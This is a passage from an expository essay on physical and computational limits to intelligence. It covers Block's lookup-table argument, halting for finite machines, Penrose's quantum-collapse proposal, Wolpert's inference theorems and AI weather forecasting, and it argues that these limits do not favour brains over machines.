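The Bekenstein bound also makes it impossible to store an answer to every possible conversation. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. He used it to argue that something can behave intelligently without being intelligent. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point in a conversation, there would be 10^75 possible conversations of 75 words. The Bekenstein bound for an object with the mass and radius of the Earth is also about 10^75 bits, so even at one bit per conversation, a table that size would be full after about 75 words, which take less than a minute to say.

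People hold much longer conversations with at most a few hundred terabytes of storage in their synapses, and a language model with a trillion parameters does it with two terabytes. Both work out each reply when they need it, using patterns that many conversations share, instead of looking up the whole conversation in a table. Similarly, Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, far more than any physical computer could examine, but Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after examining a tiny fraction of them. An AI would run into these limits only on a problem with no structure it could exploit, and a person would do no better on such a problem.

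### A kilogram of brain and a kilogram of silicon

None of these formulas depends on what the object is made of. A kilogram of brain and a kilogram of silicon have the same maximum computing speed and, if they are the same size, the same maximum memory. At the same temperature, they also need the same minimum energy to erase a bit. So these limits give no reason to think that brains can do something machines can't, or the reverse.

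Size is the important difference between brains and data centres. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on what a person eats. A data centre can be far larger, and the one in the table has 67 million times the mass of a brain. Signals also travel much faster in machines. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, so crossing a brain takes more than a millisecond. In that time, light in an optical fibre covers more than 250 km, so a machine spread across a region could pass a signal from one end to the other as quickly as a brain does.

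People can also work together and use the machines, but speech carries only a few dozen bits per second, while one optical fibre carries trillions.

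## Whether theorems about unlimited machines apply to finite ones

Turing's theorem is about machines with unlimited memory. It doesn't transfer directly to real brains and computers, because the Bekenstein bound makes each of them a finite-state machine, with a fixed, finite number of possible internal states. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder comes close to saying that the theorem doesn't apply to anything real. On her blog, Backreaction (2020), she points out that Turing's proof covers an infinitely large class of programs, whereas nobody ever needs infinitely many answers. But finite machines have limits of their own.

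### A finite machine must halt or repeat itself

If a device has N bits of memory, counting everything that can affect what it does next, and runs without outside input or randomness, we can work out whether it ever halts.

1. N bits can be in at most 2^N different states.
2. The device's present state determines its next state.
3. After 2^N steps, the device has been in 2^N + 1 states, counting the one it started in. If it hasn't halted by then, it must have been in some state twice.
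4. Whatever followed that state the first time will follow it again, so the device will run forever.

For example, a device with two bits has four states. If it goes from 00 to 01, then to 10, then back to 01, it will alternate between 01 and 10 forever. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) notes that running a program on an unlimited machine can show that it halts but never that it doesn't. Running a finite device for long enough does show whether it halts.

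The checker must be bigger than the device because it must store the device's state and count its steps. The diagonal argument shows that some difference in size is unavoidable. If a checker could correctly judge every device slightly larger than itself, we could build one of those devices from the checker and a few extra instructions that do the opposite of what it predicts.

Finite memory also doesn't help with the questions that mathematicians ask. A laptop searching for twin primes will eventually run out of memory and stop, whether or not there are infinitely many twin primes. To find out whether there are, we need to know what the program would do with unlimited memory, and a finite computer is no better at working that out than a Turing machine.

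### Three hundred bits

The check is possible in principle, but even for a tiny device, nobody could wait long enough to finish it. A device with 300 bits of memory, enough to store about 37 characters of text, has up to 2^300 states, or about 2 × 10^90. A chip that went through all of them at three billion per second would need about 2 × 10^73 years.

Faster hardware doesn't solve the problem. The Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, is the shortest time that known physics can describe. A computer that had taken one step per Planck time since the Big Bang would have taken about 8 × 10^60 steps. Sharing the work among many computers doesn't help much either, because each step depends on the one before. A table computed in advance to show where every state leads would need 2 × 10^90 entries, far more than the 10^80 or so atoms in the observable universe.

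A device can take this long. One that starts at zero, adds one at each step and halts when its 300 bits are full will run for about 2^300 steps. Yet anyone who reads its instructions can see that it will halt. A proof can make running a device unnecessary when its behavior follows a pattern that someone can understand. The number of possible states of a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 40 billion digits, and programmers still prove things about what laptops will do.

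### Finite versions of the theorem

The bounded halting problem is to decide whether a program halts within T steps. No general method is always much faster than running the program for T steps, for the same reason that Panigrahy and Sharan's accurate system needs nearly T steps. Each extra digit in T can make the worst case ten times longer. If T is 2^300, it has only 91 digits, so a question that fits on two lines can require an impossible amount of computation.

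Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a more general result in 1965, the time hierarchy theorem, by adding a clock to Turing's argument. The theorem shows that computers can solve more problems if they have substantially more time. For example, a program can solve a certain problem in slightly more than n³ steps, where n is the length of the question, but no program can solve it in about n² steps.

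1. Let q be a program that takes the text of another program p, which is n symbols long, and runs p on that text for n³ steps.
2. If p answers "yes" in that time, q answers "no". Otherwise q answers "yes".
3. Because of the clock, q always finishes, so the problem it solves is computable.
4. Suppose that some p gave the same answers as q in about n² steps. We can make p longer by adding blank lines, which don't change what it does. Once p is long enough, it finishes before the clock runs out, and q gives the opposite answer. So p doesn't give the same answers as q after all.

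This theorem is about how time grows as questions get longer. It sets no limit for questions of one fixed length, because a program could store all the answers. But storing them can be impossible. In 1974 Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer studied a simple logical language for statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them. A program can decide whether any given statement in this language is true, but they proved that a circuit that does so for all statements of up to 610 symbols needs at least 10^125 logic gates, even if its designers build answers into it. If each gate were the size of a proton, the circuit wouldn't fit in the known universe.

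Chaitin's theorem also applies to finite objects, since the threshold in the earlier example was only 30,000 bits, less than four kilobytes. There is a finite table of the true complexities of strings slightly longer than that, but the formal system can't prove the table is correct.

Hossenfelder also mentions tiles with coloured edges that must match where they touch. No program can tell, for every set of such tiles, whether they can cover an infinite plane, but she argues that we never have to tile infinite planes. Even a finite floor can be hard to tile, though. With ten kinds of tile, there are 10^100 ways to fill a ten-by-ten floor, and no known method can quickly tell, for every set of tiles and every size of floor, whether any arrangement makes all the edges match. As with all these results, many particular cases are easy.

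### If the brain is finite

Being finite matters more for the argument that human minds surpass machines. If a brain has a finite number of distinguishable states, some program can reproduce everything the person would say and do. The senses can deliver only a finite number of distinguishable signals in any short interval, so a program could contain a finite table listing, for each state and signal, what the brain does and which state it enters next, with probabilities if chance is involved.

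Lucas objected that a list compiled after someone's death doesn't explain what they could have gone on to do. This table avoids that objection because it covers every signal the person could have received. Like Ned Block's table of conversations, though, it would be far too large for anyone to build. The argument shows that a program exists, but not that anyone could write or run it. For an ordinary computer to imitate a person, the brain must also have patterns that a much shorter program can capture.

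Penrose considers a similar objection in *Shadows of the Mind*. He accepts that a computer could presumably store everything mathematicians will ever produce, but answers that this ignores how people know which statements are true. To defend his conclusion, he must then argue either that the brain uses physical processes no computer can simulate, or that a computer could produce the same answers without understanding them.

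In their survey of objections to digital consciousness, Campero and colleagues distinguish objections about which outputs a system gives for which inputs from objections about the method it uses or the material it is made of. Gödel's and Turing's theorems are about outputs, so if a program gave every answer that a mathematician would give, these theorems could not show that it lacked understanding. Someone might still have other good reasons to think that it did not understand.

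### Penrose's physics

Penrose himself holds that computers can't even simulate the relevant behaviour. This conflicts with the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process as accurately as we like. Someone could reject this and still accept the original Church–Turing thesis, which is only about what can be computed by following step-by-step instructions.

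The evidence for the physical thesis is that scientists can calculate what the known laws predict, given enough time. This includes the laws of quantum mechanics. In 1985 David Deutsch showed that quantum computers can't solve any problem that is uncomputable for ordinary ones, although they can be faster. A possible exception to the thesis is a 1981 proof by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards that a wave with computable starting conditions can develop into one that no program can calculate. But the starting wave has to be rough at ever smaller scales, and nobody knows how to make or measure such a wave. The thesis could be false, but nobody has found a physical process that violates it.

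Penrose thinks that the violation occurs when a quantum state collapses. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two positions at once, until something makes it take one of them. In his theory, gravity does this after a time of about

τ = ħ/E

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E is a gravitational energy that measures how different the two arrangements of mass are. A collapse after 25 thousandths of a second requires E to be about 4 × 10^-33 joules. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, Penrose proposed that such collapses happen in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells, and that they influence when the cells fire. The formula gives the time of the collapse but not which position results. Penrose suggests that neither chance nor any program determines that.

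The superposition would have to survive in a warm brain for 25 thousandths of a second before collapsing. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that collisions and electrical forces would destroy it in about 10^-13 seconds. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that he had analysed the wrong model. Their own estimate was between 10^-5 and 10^-4 seconds, still at least 250 times too short, though they argued that other effects could protect the state for longer.

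In 2021 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported that an underground search had not found the faint radiation that a simple version of gravitational collapse should produce. This rules out that version, though not necessarily Penrose's own. On the other side, N. S. Babcock and colleagues reported in 2024 that microtubules can emit ultraviolet light collectively, in a way that depends on quantum effects.

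None of these experiments tests whether the collapses follow an uncomputable rule, which is the step Penrose's argument most needs. Without such a rule, an ordinary computer could simulate microtubules, perhaps very slowly, even if they held superpositions for a full second. Nobody has proposed such a rule in enough detail to test, and no experiment has found signs of one. Even with the rule, a finite brain with a finite lifetime would still have its table, so the rule could matter only for an idealised brain with unlimited time and memory, or by letting a real brain do something that no program of practical size could. If the rule exists, engineers could presumably learn to use it in a machine, so it would limit ordinary computers but not every artificial device.

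### A predictor can't foresee its own answer

Other limits apply to any predictor inside the world it is predicting, whether a person or a machine. Laplace wrote in 1814 that a sufficiently clever intellect could predict the entire future from complete knowledge of the present. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved that no such intellect could exist inside the universe, even if the universe were deterministic.

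Wolpert calls his predictors inference devices. A device can be a person, a computer, or a scientist with a telescope. Let U be the set of all histories that the laws of physics allow. In each history u, the device has a setup X(u), which includes the question it is considering, and gives an answer Y(u), which is "yes" or "no". The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, there is a setup such that the device correctly answers "Does the quantity have this value?" in every history with that setup.

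This definition is generous, because a device that is right by accident still counts as inferring the answer. Even so, no device can infer its own answer. To do that, it would need a setup that guarantees the right answer to "Is your answer 'no'?" But "yes" would be wrong because its answer isn't "no", and "no" would be wrong because its answer is "no".

The proof assumes nothing about how the device works or how much memory it has, so it holds for a finite-state machine and would hold for a computer that could solve the halting problem. It still holds if someone tells the device the correct answer in advance, because the device still could not give that answer. The same reasoning limits devices that observe the present, remember the past or control events.

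Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) also proves that two devices can't both infer each other's answers if we can set up each one independently of the other. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice's answer is "yes", and ask Alice whether Bob's answer is "no". If both are right, Bob's "yes" means that Alice's answer is "yes", which means that Bob's answer is "no". Bob's "no" leads to a contradiction in the same way. So a person and an AI can't both be guaranteed to predict each other correctly. The theorem doesn't show which of them, if either, has that guarantee.

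Wolpert also proved that for any single quantity, some possible device can infer it. He wrote that the limits often don't matter in practice, because we usually care about particular quantities, not all of them. In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, Aaronson said that the basic constraint "always seemed pretty obvious to me", though he thought it useful to spell out the assumptions. That seems fair. A weather forecaster doesn't need to predict its own forecast, but the theorem matters when people respond to a prediction about themselves, as traders might if they read a forecast of the stock market.

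### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Chaos is a more practical obstacle. In Ganguly's formula for a chaotic system, each tenfold improvement in the measurements extends the forecast by the same amount, so forecasters could in principle look as far ahead as they like. The atmosphere may be harder to predict, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones, and each improvement may therefore gain less than the last. If the first tenfold improvement gained five days and each later one gained half as much as the one before, all possible improvements together would gain only ten days. Such a finite limit is the strict meaning of the butterfly effect, and the usual reason for thinking that detailed forecasts can't reach much beyond two weeks.

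*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) concludes that no AI model can make skilful forecasts of individual weather systems once the initial errors have grown as large as the weather's normal variation. Slower influences can still allow useful forecasts of some variables beyond two weeks. The argument is the same whether a person, a physics program or a neural network makes the forecast.

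The exact limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted is in dispute, partly because of AI. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions until the forecast best matched the weather that followed. This cut the average error ten days ahead by 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, forecasts of air pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days.

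The adjustments required knowing how the weather turned out, so these were not real forecasts. Some of the gain also came from correcting GraphCast's faults. The same starting conditions cut the four-day error of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim conclude that starting conditions exist from which a model can follow the real atmosphere for about a month, but nobody yet knows how to find them in advance.

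Vonich and Hakim's result might also reflect how AI models work. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models are chaotic but lack the butterfly effect in its strict sense. They trace this to training data that leave out small, fast features. The models learn the average effect of those features on the larger weather, but not how quickly errors in them spread. Versions of Pangu-Weather that step forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, small errors grew quickly, as they do in the real atmosphere, but its forecasts were useful for only two days. So slow error growth in an AI model is weak evidence that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim can reply that they compared their forecasts with the real weather, not with another run of the model.

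Hassanzadeh and colleagues also mention an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of records. Today's AI models learn from about 40 years. The estimate assumed a method that looks for a past day resembling today, and neural networks generalise in other ways, but people could easily have mistaken it for a limit on every method.

### From undecidability to "non-algorithmic understanding"

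*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) argues that undecidability affects the universe itself.

1. A final theory of physics would be a formal system, with axioms that a program can list and ordinary rules of inference.
2. It would have to be consistent and able to express arithmetic, so Gödel's theorem applies to it.
3. Some truths would therefore be unprovable in the theory. These would include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
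4. A complete account of nature therefore needs an extra ingredient that certifies these truths without following an algorithm. They call this "non-algorithmic understanding" and cite Lucas and Penrose in support.
5. A simulation follows an algorithm, so the universe can't be a simulation.

Step 3 doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem, which guarantees that there are unprovable truths about whole numbers, but not that any of them describes a black hole. Faizal and colleagues also cite Chaitin, claiming that a theory can't settle any statement whose complexity exceeds a certain threshold. Chaitin's theorem is commonly misread this way, but it limits only a theory's ability to prove that particular strings are complex.

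The examples from physics are real theorems, but about infinite systems. In 2015 Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved that no program can tell, for every infinitely large material of a certain idealised kind, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. Every piece of material anyone has measured is finite, and for any finite piece a program can calculate the energies as precisely as we like, though the calculation may take far too long to finish.

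Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, objects to the inference that the universe cannot be simulated because some truths are unprovable. His example is the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. No program can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. Yet a laptop can run the game step by step, because no step depends on the answer to that question. To show that the universe cannot be simulated, one would have to show that its next step depends on the answer to an undecidable question.

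This objection defeats step 5. Redden goes too far when he says the Church–Turing thesis is the reason nobody has shown that a machine more powerful than Turing's can be built, because whether physics allows such machines is the question in dispute. His argument shows that undecidability gives no reason to think the universe is uncomputable, but it might still be.

Hossenfelder, quoted on the blog Skeptophilia, objects that the paper assumes what it sets out to prove: "We have never measured any quantity that is provably uncomputable." Smith and Stocks (2026), in *The Meta-Theory of Everything and The Retreat into Mysticism*, accept that a theory of everything would be incomplete, but see no reason to fill the gap with a kind of understanding nobody has described. They would rather accept that some questions have no answer within a theory, and note that physics has always made progress with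 incomplete theories.

Others welcomed the paper. *Discussion on Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, a letter in the same journal, endorses its main conclusion. Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, calls it brave and highly original but asks for a clarification, because readers might think non-algorithmic understanding belongs only to human minds. He suggests it is a feature of nature.

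The physicists Faizal, Krauss and colleagues agreed in their 2026 *Reply to “Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything”*. They write that their claim is about reality, not human thought, and that they take no position on whether human thought is algorithmic. So even if they were right about physics, their argument would not show that people have any advantage over machines.

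They also argue that physical reality can't be inconsistent and must therefore contain truths that no algorithm captures. This is correct in one sense, because the truths about whole numbers are consistent and no program can list them all. But that doesn't mean any physical process has to work them out. The Game of Life is also consistent, and a laptop can run it without settling any undecidable question.
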